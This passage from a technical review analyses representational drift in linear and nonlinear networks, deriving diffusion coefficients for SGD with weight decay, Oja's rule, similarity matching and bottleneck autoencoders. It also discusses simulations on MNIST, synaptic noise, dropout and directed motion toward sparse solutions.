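(ηγ²/4s)(⟨x⁴⟩/s² − 1)

for the length of the pattern along an axis, where x is the input's component on that axis. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1, this is ηγ²/2, so a pattern of length 0.98 typically varies by 0.002. If the component is always +1 or −1, the predicted variance is zero, because every example then pushes the length by exactly as much as weight decay does in the opposite direction. Fluctuation and diffusion thus depend on the fourth moments of the inputs as well as their variances.

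This decay time is an extrapolation from the initial slope, because simulating all the copies for 4.4 × 10¹¹ updates would be impractical. The extrapolation is fairly safe, and safer than it would be in most networks, because the symmetry keeps both the curvature and the noise the same all along the manifold.

### A frequent stimulus drifts more slowly

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov then showed the network one fixed stimulus of length 1 with probability α, and a random Gaussian stimulus otherwise. The mean square of the input along the frequent stimulus stays at 1, but in the other directions it falls to 1 − α. When α is small and n is large, the diffusion coefficients are approximately

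- n²η³γ⁴(1 + 7α/4)/16 for the frequent stimulus, and
- n²η³γ⁴(1 + 3α)/16 for a background stimulus at right angles to it.

The frequent stimulus therefore drifts more slowly than the background. For α much larger than γ, the approximation for a background stimulus becomes n²η³γ⁴/(16(1 − α)³), and the coefficient for the frequent stimulus is smaller by the factor

(16 − 28α + 15α² − 2α³) / (8(2 − α)).

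At α = 0.5 this factor is 0.46, so the pattern for the frequent stimulus diffuses less than half as fast. Its length also has a tenth of the variance. Simulations with ten inputs confirmed both differences over a range of α.

Both diffusion coefficients increase with α, so showing a stimulus more often does not stabilise its hidden pattern in absolute terms, even though it drifts more slowly than the background patterns. According to the large-n formulas, raising α from 0 to 0.5 makes background patterns diffuse eight times as fast and the frequent one 3.7 times as fast. This is partly because background stimuli become rarer while weight decay continues at the same rate. At α = 0.5, the output for a background stimulus falls short by 8% instead of 4%, so these examples produce larger relative errors. An experiment should therefore compare frequent and rare stimuli within the same environment,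 because comparing the same stimulus in two environments could give the opposite result.

Patterns that all rotate together can still drift at different speeds, because a point near the axis of a rotation moves less than a point far from it. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov suggest that the rotation axes are on average closer to the frequent stimulus's pattern, because learning tends to preserve the responses that are trained most often.

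This prediction agrees qualitatively with recordings from the piriform cortex, in which responses to a familiar odour drifted more slowly. The agreement is only weak evidence that sampling noise causes the drift. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov mention a model by Qin and colleagues in which synaptic noise causes the drift and directions with larger input variance drift more slowly. A frequent stimulus adds variance along its own direction, so that model could plausibly produce a similar pattern.

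### No weight decay, other tasks and nonlinear units

Without weight decay, the drift disappears because the network can reproduce every input exactly. The network then has 300 flat dimensions, but no noise moves the parameters along them. Weight decay removes more than half of these flat dimensions and supplies all the noise that drives diffusion along some of the rest. Halving γ from 0.04 to 0.02 makes the diffusion about 16 times slower.

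Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, independently support this. They derived the exact covariance of the gradient noise for linear networks of any depth that learn a fixed linear map from Gaussian inputs without weight decay. One term of the covariance depends on the mismatch between the network and its target, and another depends on label noise. The mismatch is zero at a solution, so the covariance vanishes there if there is no label noise. In their simulations, the learned strength of the target's leading component ended up concentrated at the correct value without label noise, but kept fluctuating around it with label noise.

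The identity task is a less serious restriction. Pashakhanloo later extended the calculation to any linear map whose nonzero singular values all equal 1. If the map has rank k, the network must use k input dimensions and ignore the other n − k. For inputs of variance 1 in the relevant dimensions and λ in the ignored ones, the diffusion coefficient is

D = η³γ⁴(k − 1)[k + 2 + ½(n − k)r] / (16(1 − γ)), with r = λ²(1 − γ)/(λ(1 − γ) + γ).

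When k = n, this reduces to the earlier formula. Because of the additional term, stimuli the network has learned to ignore still speed up the drift of the relevant ones. With five relevant inputs and five ignored inputs of variance 1, D is about a third larger than without the ignored inputs. The factor γ⁴ remains, so the drift also vanishes without weight decay in this larger family of tasks.

The most important limitation is that the network is linear. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov expect nonlinear networks to drift too, and more slowly for frequent stimuli, but they did not test this. Their general equations for fluctuation and diffusion apply to any network with a smooth solution manifold, but a nonlinear network may not have one. The 145 flat dimensions exist because a linear hidden layer can be rotated freely. A layer of ReLU units cannot, and weight decay removes the rescaling directions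 it would otherwise have. With an unending stream of varied inputs, the remaining solutions could be isolated points, and the parameters would then only fluctuate around them.

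## Exact results for Oja's rule, similarity matching and bottleneck networks

Inputs that a network has learned to ignore can make its responses to other inputs drift. Pashakhanloo calculated this effect for two brain-inspired learning rules, Oja's rule and similarity matching, and for SGD in a network with a narrow hidden layer. In all three cases, the drift can occur without weight decay, which supplied all the noise in the network with the wide hidden layer.

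### Learning the principal subspace

A network with n inputs and m < n outputs cannot pass on everything it receives. It loses least if it keeps the m perpendicular directions in which the input varies most. These directions span the *principal subspace*. Below, "learned" inputs lie in this subspace and "ignored" inputs are perpendicular to it.

Oja proposed a rule in 1982 that finds the first of these directions with a single neuron. The neuron's output is y = w·x, and its weights change by

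Δw = η(yx − y²w).

The term yx is *Hebbian*, meaning it strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides are active together. Alone, it would make the weights grow without limit, so Oja added the term −y²w, which shrinks them. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) show in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* that the average change in the squared length of w is proportional to 1 − |w|². The weight vector therefore settles at length 1, pointing in either direction along the axis of greatest variance. These two solutions are isolated points, so a single neuron has no flat direction.

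With m outputs, y = Wx and the rule becomes

ΔW = ηy(x − Wᵀy)ᵀ.

The vector Wᵀy reconstructs the input from the outputs. Each weight changes in proportion to the product of its output and the reconstruction error in its input. Averaged over the data, the update is ηWΣ(I − WᵀW), where Σ is again the average of xxᵀ. This update is zero at the stable solutions, where the rows of W have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and span the principal subspace.

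Rotating or reflecting the outputs replaces W with QW, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. This leaves WᵀW unchanged and multiplies the average update by Q, so an update of zero stays zero. Oja's rule therefore determines W only up to a rotation or reflection of the outputs, and the solution manifold has m(m − 1)/2 dimensions.

### Zero modes and restoring forces

Oja's rule does not start from a loss, so the Jacobian of the mean update takes the place of the Hessian. (We keep the sign convention in which a positive eigenvalue means a restoring force.) Pashakhanloo splits every possible deviation from a solution into three subspaces:

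| Deviation | Number | Eigenvalue | Number for n = 50, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs start to respond to ignored inputs | m(n − m) | learned variance − ignored variance | 600 |
| Output patterns change length or stop being perpendicular | m(m + 1)/2 | sum of two learned variances | 465 |
| Output patterns rotate rigidly | m(m − 1)/2 | 0 | 435 |

The 1,500 weights in the last column thus have 1,065 directions with a restoring force and 435 zero modes.

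The first eigenvalue is a difference because it reflects two opposing effects. Suppose an output that represents a learned axis also starts responding slightly to an ignored axis. The Hebbian term strengthens this stray response in proportion to the ignored variance, while the rest of the rule weakens it in proportion to the learned variance, so it dies out only if the learned variance is larger. If the two variances were equal, the data would not determine which axis to keep, and the network would have additional zero modes.

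When the learned inputs have variance 1 and the ignored inputs have variance 0.1, a stray response has an eigenvalue of 0.9. At η = 0.01, its relaxation time is about 111 updates. Changes in length or perpendicularity have an eigenvalue of 2 and a relaxation time of 50 updates at the same η.

### How ignored inputs cause rotation

Let x∥ be the learned part of an example and x⊥ the ignored part. At a solution, the reconstruction Wᵀy equals x∥, so the part it misses is x⊥. The outputs respond only to x∥. Oja's rule therefore gives

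ΔW = ηWx∥x⊥ᵀ.

(Some text versions of the paper print x∥ twice in this formula. The conference version of Pashakhanloo's paper has x⊥ in the second place, as the substitution requires.)

At a solution, an example moves the weights only if it has both a learned part and an ignored part, as when an animal smells a familiar odour against a background. Without a learned part the outputs are zero, and without an ignored part the reconstruction is perfect, so the weights do not change in either case. If every example had only one of the two parts, the network would stop moving altogether, however often the ignored inputs appeared.

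The update for a mixed example has no tangent component. It makes the outputs respond to inputs they should ignore, and updates on later examples turn these responses into a rotation. For example, suppose a network has three inputs and two outputs, and the outputs copy x₁ and x₂ and ignore x₃.

1. The example (1, 0, 1) adds η to the weight from x₃ to the first output. Call this stray weight ρ.
2. When the next example is (0, 1, 1), the first output is ρ when it should be zero.
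3. The reconstruction then contains an unwanted ρ along x₁. Since the second output is active, the rule corrects this error by changing the weight from x₁ to the second output by −ηρ.

Half of this last change is a rotation of both outputs by ηρ/2 radians. The other half makes them slightly less perpendicular, and the restoring force removes it. With η = 0.01, ρ is 0.01 and the rotation is 0.00005 radians. The example (0, 1, −1) would have rotated the outputs by the same angle in the opposite direction, so with Gaussian inputs the rotations again add up to a random walk.

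During continued training, each stray weight fluctuates with a variance of ηλ⊥/(2(1 − λ⊥)) when the learned inputs have variance 1 and the ignored ones λ⊥. For λ⊥ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, it is typically about 0.024. The rotation needs a second factor of λ⊥, because a stray weight has an effect only when its ignored input is present. Each of the n − m ignored axes contributes, and a given pattern can turn towards m − 1 others. For small λ⊥, the total diffusion coefficient of a learned pattern is

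D = η³λ⊥²(m − 1)(n − m)/8.

With η = 0.01, λ⊥ = 0.1, n = 50 and m = 30, D is 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ squared radians per update. The average similarity between a pattern and its starting position then falls by a factor of e in about 1.4 million updates. Halving η makes this eight times longer. (Without the approximation for small λ⊥, the denominator gains a factor of 1 − λ⊥, which shortens the 1.4 million to about 1.2 million.)

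The formula gives zero drift when m = n, because the network then discards no input directions, and when m = 1, because a single output has no other direction to rotate towards. For n = 50, drift is fastest with 25 or 26 outputs.

Pashakhanloo compared the formula with simulations of a network with five inputs and three outputs, and they agreed closely across different learning rates and levels of ignored variance. In a larger demonstration with 50 inputs, 30 outputs and η = 0.025, the network stayed in the correct subspace and the learned patterns kept their length, but their directions gradually changed. The directions changed faster when the ignored variance was raised or when 30 more ignored inputs were added. According to the formula, adding those inputs should multiply D by 2.5.

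### Unequal variances under Oja's rule

Real inputs rarely have the same variance along every learned axis. For this case, Pashakhanloo gives the coefficient for rotation between the patterns of two learned axes, r and s, as

(η³/16) Σ λ_ν² [λ_r/(1 − λ_ν/λ_r) + λ_s/(1 − λ_ν/λ_s)],

where the sum runs over the ignored axes ν. The last step of the derivation seems to exchange r and s. A stray response belonging to r causes a rotation towards s only when an example has a component along s, so the fluctuation of r should go with the variance of s. The bracket then becomes λ_r/(1 − λ_ν/λ_s) + λ_s/(1 − λ_ν/λ_r). With λ_r = 2 and λ_s = 1, this raises the result by 2% for an ignored variance of 0.1 and by 14% for 0.5.

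A second problem, which can matter more, is that the derivation measures rotation with a perpendicular projection and so assumes that the three subspaces are at right angles. But a rotation changes the two weights that link r and s by equal and opposite amounts, while the distortion that the restoring force removes changes them in the ratio λ_r to λ_s. These directions are perpendicular only if λ_r = λ_s. Otherwise the projection counts part of this short-lived distortion as lasting rotation.

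Separating the two correctly multiplies the coefficient by about 4λ_rλ_s/(λ_r + λ_s)² when the ignored variances are small. This factor is 0.89 if one learned variance is twice the other and 0.64 if it is four times as large. Both corrections vanish when the learned variances are equal, so they do not affect the formula for D above.

### Similarity matching

Oja's rule with several outputs is hard to reconcile with biology because it is not *local*, meaning that each weight change does not depend only on the synapse's own strength and the activity of the two neurons it connects. Each change also requires the reconstruction of the synapse's input, which depends on the activity and weights of all the other outputs.

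In *Why do similarity matching objectives lead to Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks?*, Pehlevan, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2017) derive a local rule from the aim of making any two outputs as similar as the inputs that caused them. They measure similarity by the dot product and minimise the squared difference between input and output similarities, summed over all pairs of examples. Rotating all the outputs together preserves every dot product, so this problem also has a continuous set of solutions.

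To make the problem local, they introduce two matrices. W stands in for the average product of outputs and inputs, and M for the average product of outputs with one another. The objective then splits into separate terms for individual synapses, with a minimum over W and a maximum over M. In the resulting network, W contains the connections from the inputs, and M contains inhibitory connections between the outputs. For each example, the activity quickly settles at y = M⁻¹Wx, and then the weights change:

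ΔW = η(yxᵀ − W) and ΔM = η(yyᵀ − M).

Each weight moves towards the current product of the activities of the two units it connects. The rule for W is Hebbian, and the rule for M is *anti-Hebbian* because outputs that are active together come to inhibit each other more strongly. This inhibition stops the outputs from all learning the same direction. The matrix F = M⁻¹W now has the role that W had in Oja's rule, and at a solution its rows are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the principal subspace.

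### Why the Jacobian is not symmetric

When a learning rule follows the gradient of a loss, its Jacobian is a Hessian and therefore symmetric, so weight a affects the update of weight b exactly as b affects the update of a. In similarity matching, W descends the objective while M ascends it, so the effect of a weight in W on the update of a weight in M has the opposite sign to the reverse effect.

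A network with one input of variance 1 and one output shows this. The average updates of W and M are η(W/M − W) and η(W²/M² − M), and W = M = 1 is one solution. At this solution, raising M by a small amount ε changes the average update of W by −ηε, but raising W by ε changes the average update of M by +2ηε. The eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, 2), with eigenvalues 1 and 2. Both directions have a restoring force, but they are only 18 degrees apart.

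In larger networks, the rotations may also be oblique to the other eigenvectors, so a perpendicular projection can give the wrong final displacement. Suppose a system has the zero mode (1, 0) and a restoring force along (1, 1). A displacement of (0.03, 0.01) is the sum of 0.02 times the first vector and 0.01 times the second. The second part decays completely, so the system ends up 0.02 from its position before the displacement. A perpendicular projection onto (1, 0) would predict 0.03.

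Pashakhanloo therefore writes each deviation as a sum of eigenvectors, Nπ, where the columns of N are the eigenvectors and π contains their coefficients. Since the Jacobian only scales each eigenvector, the average update changes each coefficient independently of the others, by −η times its eigenvalue times its current value. A coefficient with eigenvalue zero does not change on average. This holds only to first order in the deviation, but that is enough to identify the directions in which the network can diffuse, even though there is no loss function.

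For n = 50 and m = 30, the network has 2,400 weights, including those between outputs. The 435 rotations are again the zero modes. Moving in 600 other directions makes the outputs respond to ignored inputs, and the eigenvalue is one minus the ratio of ignored to learned variance. Another 900 directions have eigenvalue 1 and change M but not F. The remaining 465 have eigenvalue 2 and change the lengths of the rows of F and the angles between them.

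In similarity matching, an example at a solution changes F by ηM⁻¹Fx∥x⊥ᵀ, which is Oja's update multiplied by M⁻¹. Sampling noise also makes M fluctuate, but to leading order these fluctuations do not rotate the outputs. If all the learned variances are 1, M is the identity matrix and the two updates are the same, so similarity matching has the same diffusion coefficient as Oja's rule, even though its synapses use only local information.

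With unequal variances, the coefficient for axes r and s is

(η³/(16λ_rλ_s)) Σ λ_ν² [1/(1 − λ_ν/λ_r) + 1/(1 − λ_ν/λ_s)].

This rate depends only on ratios of variances, because M adjusts to the overall strength of the input. Doubling every variance therefore leaves the rate unchanged, but under Oja's rule it makes the outputs diffuse eight times faster.

### Does similarity matching reach the solution manifold?

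The diffusion formulas describe a network already near a solution. Pehlevan and colleagues proved a local result about convergence to a solution. If M learns at least as fast as W, the only linearly stable fixed points are those whose outputs represent the principal subspace. Their definition of stability allows a small disturbance to leave the rows of F rotated within that subspace, because disturbances along the zero modes do not decay.

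Convergence from a typical starting point is harder to prove. Centorrino, Bullo and Russo (2025), in *Similarity Matching Networks*, study a version in which activity changes fastest, the connections between outputs more slowly, and the connections from the inputs slowest. They prove that it reaches a solution from almost every random start, assuming two conjectures that they support with numerical experiments.

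*Global stability of a Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network for principal subspace learning* (Lipshutz and Lipshutz, 2026) does not rely on either conjecture. It proves that when W and M learn at the same rate, as in Pashakhanloo's calculation, the network converges in two phases from almost every starting point.

In the first phase, the rows of F become perpendicular and reach length 1. The proof uses the difference WWᵀ − M², which is zero exactly when the rows meet both conditions. Under the average equations, this difference shrinks exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the data. At η = 0.01, it falls by a factor of e about every 50 updates, in agreement with the eigenvalue of 2. The complete rule is not gradient descent, but it resembles gradient descent in the second phase, when W follows the gradient of a potential whose minima correspond to the principal subspace.

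The theorem establishes convergence to the m(m − 1)/2-dimensional set of solutions but does not single out any point on it. It applies to the averaged equations in the limit of very small steps, which contain no sampling noise. Lipshutz and Lipshutz also simulated the online rule with four inputs, two outputs and 100 random starts. The simulations went through the same two phases, except that fluctuations kept WWᵀ − M² from shrinking to zero.

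Their learning rate fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Under the η³ law, the total diffusion would then be finite, because the sum of 1/t³ converges, and the outputs would eventually stop rotating. They would drift indefinitely only if the learning rate did not approach zero, or approached it much more slowly.

### A bottleneck trained by SGD

A two-layer linear network can learn the same subspace by ordinary gradient descent if it is trained to reproduce its n inputs through a hidden layer of p units. As before, the hidden activity is Ux and the output is WUx, but now p is smaller than n and there is no weight decay. At a solution, WU keeps the part of each input that lies in the learned subspace and removes the rest.

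Pashakhanloo considers solutions with balanced weights, where U = Wᵀ. With n = 50 and p = 30, the network has 3,000 weights, and the Hessian has 2,100 positive eigenvalues and 900 zero eigenvalues. Of the 900 zero modes, 435 rotate the hidden patterns, and the remaining 465 stretch one layer while shrinking the other.

The reconstruction error at a solution is x⊥, as it is under Oja's rule. SGD adds ηx⊥(Ux)ᵀ to the second layer, W, but does not change the first layer, U, because the error reaches U through Wᵀ, which maps x⊥ to zero. The output then has a small component along the ignored inputs. Later examples correct this mainly by changing W back. Until then, Wᵀ does not map x⊥ exactly to zero, so part of the error reaches U, and the resulting change can start a rotation.

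A pure rotation has to turn both layers together. A change to the first layer alone is half a rotation and half a mismatch between the layers, and the restoring force removes the mismatch. Each rotation step is therefore half as long as under Oja's rule, and diffusion is four times slower:

D = η³λ⊥²(p − 1)(n − p)/32.

With the same numbers as before, the similarity takes about 5.5 million updates to fall by a factor of e. (The general formula for unequal variances seems to lack a factor in one projection, but this makes no difference to the formula above when λ⊥ is small.)

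Simulations agreed with this rate too, but the assumption of balanced weights limits how far one can extrapolate it. WᵀW − UUᵀ changes only at second order, for the same reason that a² − b² does in the two-weight network. Each example changes it by η² times the difference between the squared gradients of the two layers. At a solution, the first layer's gradient is zero and the second layer's is not, so the second layer grows while the first shrinks.

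For η = 0.01, λ⊥ = 0.1, n = 50 and p = 30, this imbalance initially grows by 0.0002 per update. After about 6,500 updates, the first layer should be roughly 20% smaller than at the start, long before the hidden patterns have rotated noticeably. Ziyin and colleagues describe this kind of directed motion, in which the weights move towards a point where the gradient noise in the two layers is equal. The formula for D is reliable near balance, where Pashakhanloo derived it, but it should not hold for millions of updates unless something such as weight decay keeps the layers balanced.

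### Comparing the four networks

Pashakhanloo's fourth network has a wide hidden layer and is trained with weight decay to reproduce a linear map of rank k. When γ is much smaller than λ⊥, its diffusion coefficient simplifies to the last formula in the table. The times are for η = 0.01, λ⊥ = 0.1, 50 inputs, 30 learned dimensions and γ = 0.04.

| Network | D | Updates for similarity to fall by a factor of e |
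|---|---|---|
| Oja's rule | η³λ⊥²(m − 1)(n − m)/8 | 1.4 million |
| Similarity matching | η³λ⊥²(m − 1)(n − m)/8 | 1.4 million |
| Bottleneck, SGD | η³λ⊥²(p − 1)(n − p)/32 | 5.5 million, if balanced |
| Wide hidden layer, SGD with weight decay | η³γ⁴(k − 1)[k + 2 + (n − k)λ⊥/2]/16 | 6.5 billion |

All four coefficients follow the η³ law. The last row differs greatly from the others because the errors differ in size. A network that can represent only part of its input cannot reconstruct the rest, whereas the wide network makes errors only because weight decay shrinks its output by 4%.

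In the wide network, ignored inputs are instead those that the task maps to zero, so they can have more variance than the learned ones. At λ⊥ = 0.1, they add about 2% to the drift, but at λ⊥ = 10 they make it about four times as fast. The number of outputs affects the drift only through the rank of the task, as Pashakhanloo confirmed in simulations that varied the two separately.

The coefficient for the wide network grows only linearly with λ⊥. Ignored inputs still contribute two factors of λ⊥, but they also strengthen the restoring force, because training on each one helps correct the network's stray response. When λ⊥ is much larger than γ, this cancels one of the factors. In the other three networks, the restoring force comes mainly from the learned inputs, so both factors remain.

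The rules also differ in which learned patterns drift fastest. If the ignored variances are small and fixed, doubling the variance of two learned axes doubles the rate at which their patterns rotate towards each other under Oja's rule and in a balanced bottleneck, but reduces it to a quarter under similarity matching. Two networks that extract the same subspace from the same data can therefore differ in whether strong or weak inputs have the more stable patterns.

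## Simulations of drift with real data, nonlinear units and other noise

The diffusion formulas describe linear networks, and most assume Gaussian inputs. Simulations can drop these restrictions and include kinds of noise that are hard to treat exactly.

### Handwritten digits

Pashakhanloo replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A linear network was trained to reproduce the 784 pixels of each image through a bottleneck of two hidden units. Between updates 16,000 and 100,000, the hidden patterns of ten sample digits rotated together almost rigidly.

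To see how drift depends on network size, Pashakhanloo reduced each image to its 20 strongest principal components and trained networks that differed in m, the number of outputs (or of hidden units, in the bottleneck network). As m increased, drift under all three learning rules of the previous section first sped up, then slowed down, and stopped at m = 20.

Two opposing factors produce this curve, as in the formulas for Gaussian inputs. Adding outputs gives each pattern more directions to rotate towards, but leaves fewer ignored components to supply noise. If the ignored components all had the same small variance, the rate with m outputs would be proportional to (m − 1)(20 − m), which is 18 for two outputs, 90 for ten or eleven, and 0 for twenty. In MNIST the variances are unequal, and each new output takes the highest-variance component out of the ignored set. The noise therefore falls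 faster than 20 − m, so under Oja's rule the peak should occur with fewer outputs.

The measured curves matched the theory closely, but Pashakhanloo compared normalised rates, so the match is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the absolute speed of drift. The absence of drift at 20 outputs also depends on the preprocessing. If the networks had received all the pixels, the weaker components would still have caused some drift.

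### Sampling noise against synaptic noise

In another set of simulations, Pashakhanloo added a random number with variance ησ² to every weight at each update of Oja's rule. Unlike sampling noise, this synaptic noise moves the weights directly along the zero modes, even at an exact solution.

Along a tangent vector of length 1, each kick has variance ησ². The kick rotates two output patterns together, and the squared angle is half the squared displacement of the weights. The definition of a diffusion coefficient supplies another factor of one half, so each pair of patterns rotates with

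D = ησ²/4.

This value is the same for every pair when the learned inputs have equal variances. If one variance is twice the other, correcting for the oblique directions described in the previous section makes the rotation about 11% faster. Sampling noise, by contrast, generally rotates some pairs faster than others. The total diffusion coefficient of a pattern is (m − 1)ησ²/4, which rises steadily with the number of outputs and does not depend on the ignored inputs.

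Sampling noise adds η³λ⊥²(m − 1)(n − m)/8 to the drift rate. The two contributions are equal at σ = ηλ⊥√((n − m)/2), which Pashakhanloo gives as roughly ηλ⊥√(n − m). The drift rate grows as σ² above this strength and levels off below it at the value set by the ignored inputs.

With the earlier values η = 0.01, λ⊥ = 0.1, n = 50 and m = 30, synaptic noise matches sampling noise when each weight's random change has a standard deviation of about 0.0003 per update, or 0.2% of a typical weight. In the wide network with weight decay, a few millionths of a typical weight were enough. Sampling noise is therefore a much more plausible main cause of drift in a network that has to discard part of its input than in the wide network, although slower learning increases the relative contribution of synaptic noise.

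On the MNIST data, stronger synaptic noise gradually removed the falling half of the curve, until drift simply increased with the number of outputs. Experimenters can hardly change the number of neurons in a brain area, but they could change the amount of irrelevant stimulation. Increasing it should speed up drift if sampling noise matters, and make little difference if synaptic noise dominates.

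### Coordinated random walks of receptive fields

Qin and colleagues (2023) based their model of drift on similarity matching, with synaptic noise added to its Hebbian and anti-Hebbian updates.

The linear version shows what sets the diffusion coefficients. At a solution, the eigenvalues of M are the learned variances, so a random change in W has less effect on the response F = M⁻¹W along an axis with a large variance. If the noise adds variance v to each weight in W at every update, the Jacobian from the previous section gives

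D = v(1/λ_r² + 1/λ_s²)/8

for rotation between the patterns of axes r and s. Independent noise of the same strength in M doubles this. Doubling both input variances reduces D to a quarter, so strong inputs have more stable patterns.

Under similarity matching, synaptic noise and sampling noise both produce slower drift for strong inputs, so this pattern does not indicate which source of noise causes the drift in this network. Under Oja's rule, however, stronger learned inputs speed up diffusion from sampling noise but not from synaptic noise.

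In the nonlinear version, each neuron has a receptive field, so it responds only to a limited range of stimuli, such as nearby positions. According to Ratzon and colleagues, these fields move in an undirected random walk, and neighbouring fields move in a coordinated way. Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, add that neurons with the strongest responses drift least, and that the activity drifts in every dimension, so no fixed set of output weights could keep reading it correctly.

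Pashakhanloo found similar behaviour without synaptic noise in a network that encodes positions on a ring. Two inputs, x₁ = cos θ and x₂ = sin θ, give the position, and six others carry irrelevant noise. Ten nonlinear hidden units feed two outputs that have to reproduce x₁ and x₂. After training by SGD with weight decay, the hidden units had receptive fields that together covered the ring.

The fields moved to different positions between updates 1.25 million and 5 million, but the dot products between the hidden patterns for different positions stayed stable. On average over 80 runs, stronger noise in the irrelevant channels made the patterns change faster.

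The task can give this network a flat direction, even though its hidden layer cannot rotate freely and weight decay prevents rescaling. If all positions are equally likely, one can rotate the plane of x₁ and x₂ before the first layer and rotate it back after the second. This moves every receptive field around the ring by the same angle and leaves both the average loss and the weight penalty unchanged.

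The loss on a single example can still change along this direction, unless the network reproduces every position equally well. Sampling noise may therefore push the weights directly along it, and diffusion would then follow the η² law instead of the η³ law. The simulation shows that irrelevant noise can speed up drift in a nonlinear network, but Pashakhanloo derived no rate for this network, so the result doesn't establish how fast such drift is in general.

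### Dropout and other injected noise

Aitken and colleagues compared several kinds of noise in convolutional networks, which scan images with small learned filters. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, until the accuracy was steady. They then continued training on two of the classes and followed the activity of the last hidden layer. With sampling noise alone, this activity changed very little. Next they added one of five kinds of noise to that layer:

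- Gaussian noise in each unit's summed input
- Gaussian noise in the gradients of the incoming weights, which amounts to synaptic noise
- node dropout, which silences each unit with probability p
- weight dropout, which removes each incoming weight with probability p
- multiplication of each unit's activity by a random number with mean 1

All five kinds of noise changed the activity while the accuracy stayed steady, but the geometry of the changes differed. In recordings from the visual cortex of mice, the activity changed most along the directions in which responses to a stimulus already varied most. Part of the variance along these directions then shifted to other directions. Node dropout with p = 0.5 reproduced this pattern best. Weight dropout and multiplicative noise reproduced it less well, and the two kinds of additive noise reproduced it poorly.

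The effect seems to come from silencing the most variable units. A version of dropout that targeted them produced the same pattern while silencing only 17 units at a time, compared with 42 for ordinary dropout. When Aitken and colleagues targeted the least variable units instead, the activity changed little.

The kind of noise also affected how far the output weights rotated. Over five passes through the data, these weights, which read the hidden layer, rotated by 2.6 degrees under node dropout and 18.6 degrees under gradient noise. Under dropout, the activity moved almost at right angles to the output weights, which kept the classification stable on average. This angle may not need a special mechanism, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular.

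These simulations are weaker evidence about diffusion along a solution manifold. The size of the change in activity between two measurements hardly depended on the time between them, once that time was longer than the interval between changes to the set of silenced units. Under free diffusion, the change would have kept growing with time, at least until the activity had spread over the whole manifold.

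*An integrative account of drift* in *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) counts changes as drift only if they do not revert to a mean. Much of the change under dropout may not meet this definition. For instance, if dropout was active during the measurements, activity would differ between two times even with fixed weights, because different units would be silenced. Aitken and colleagues chose to study this regime because the changes in their mouse recordings also depended little on the number of days between sessions.

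### Directed change after learning

Ratzon and colleagues found that networks can keep changing in a consistent direction long after they have learned a task. In their main simulation, an agent moves along a corridor with textured walls, and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units predicts the agent's next view from its current view and velocity. They trained the network by gradient descent with synaptic noise.

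The loss fell quickly and then stayed level. Over a much longer period, more and more hidden units stopped responding to any input, while the activity of the remaining units became more informative about the agent's position. The preferred positions of individual units also changed, but at a slowing rate.

Ratzon and colleagues then ran 1,151 simulations, each with 100 hidden units and ten million updates, varying the task, learning rule, initial weights and kind of noise. All but a few showed fast learning followed by much slower directed motion. The fraction of active units fell in almost all of the 616 simulations that did not combine SGD with label noise.

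In 178 simulations that differed only in noise strength, the time this took varied by orders of magnitude, but the final fraction was the same in all runs that finished. Gradient descent without noise caused no change after the loss had settled. Adam and a related rule, RMSprop, reduced the number of active units even without added noise. A rule that tries random weight changes did the same, and it is more plausible for a brain because it needs no gradients.

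The theory of directed motion explains part of this. Synaptic noise pushes a network towards a smaller product of the Hessian's positive eigenvalues, or equivalently a smaller sum of their logarithms. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so this push shrinks small eigenvalues fastest, as Ratzon and colleagues observed. A unit that is silent for every input contributes only zero eigenvalues, and the number of nonzero eigenvalues closely followed the number of active units. (The theorem assumes a constant number of positive eigenvalues, so it can describe how a unit approaches silence but not what happens when it falls silent.)

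Label noise reduces the sum of the eigenvalues instead. It silenced fewer units completely, but the units came to respond to fewer inputs.

Ratzon and colleagues also ran the published code of Qin and colleagues. The simulated network, too, slowly lost active units before reaching the stage Qin and colleagues had studied, in which the fraction of active units is constant and only their tuning changes. The two accounts therefore mainly describe different periods of the same process.

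Directed motion dominates drift soon after learning. An undirected random walk describes drift better once the fraction of active units and similar statistics have stopped changing. It is also correct from the start if the only flat directions are rotations that leave the curvature unchanged and the noise has no directional bias. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that directed motion may never end in natural environments, because the task keeps changing slowly.

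A result by Braun and colleagues may explain why the similarities between patterns stay stable in the later period. In two-layer linear networks, robustness to parameter noise determines these similarities, but robustness to input noise does not. If synaptic noise first drives a network to robust solutions, later diffusion can rotate the patterns but cannot change the similarities between them. Their simulations suggest that the same principle holds in nonlinear networks.

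### Sparse solutions without a directed force

Natrajan and Fitzgerald found that undirected diffusion within the solution space of a nonlinear network can also reduce the number of active units. A decline in active units therefore does not prove that noise pushes the network towards flatter solutions.

The network has 15 inputs, 12 neurons and one output, and it must give the correct output for eight input patterns. A neuron is silent when its summed input is negative, and its activity stops increasing when the input exceeds 5. Between these limits the neuron is *engaged*, meaning that small changes in its input affect its activity. The output weights are fixed. The other 180 weights must satisfy eight equations, one for each pattern, which leaves 172 flat dimensions. Moving the weights along 84 of these does not change any neuron's summed input for any of the patterns.

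After training the network, Natrajan and Fitzgerald turned off learning and moved the weights at random, in steps that kept all eight outputs exactly right. The inputs to silent and saturated neurons could change freely up to the threshold, where the neuron became engaged. The inputs to engaged neurons had to change together so that their effects on the output cancelled. If a step would have taken an engaged neuron past a threshold, the simulation shortened the step so that the neuron stopped at the threshold and left the engaged group.

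The fraction of engaged neurons fell at first, then stayed low while which neurons were engaged kept changing. By then, random weight changes caused smaller output errors than they had just after learning, because small changes do not affect silent or saturated neurons.

An example with two neurons shows why diffusion favours such solutions. Suppose their activities must add up to 4. If both are active, their summed inputs lie on the segment from (4, 0) to (0, 4), which has length 5.7. If the first neuron is silent, the second must receive exactly 4, but the first can receive any negative input. The same holds with the neurons swapped.

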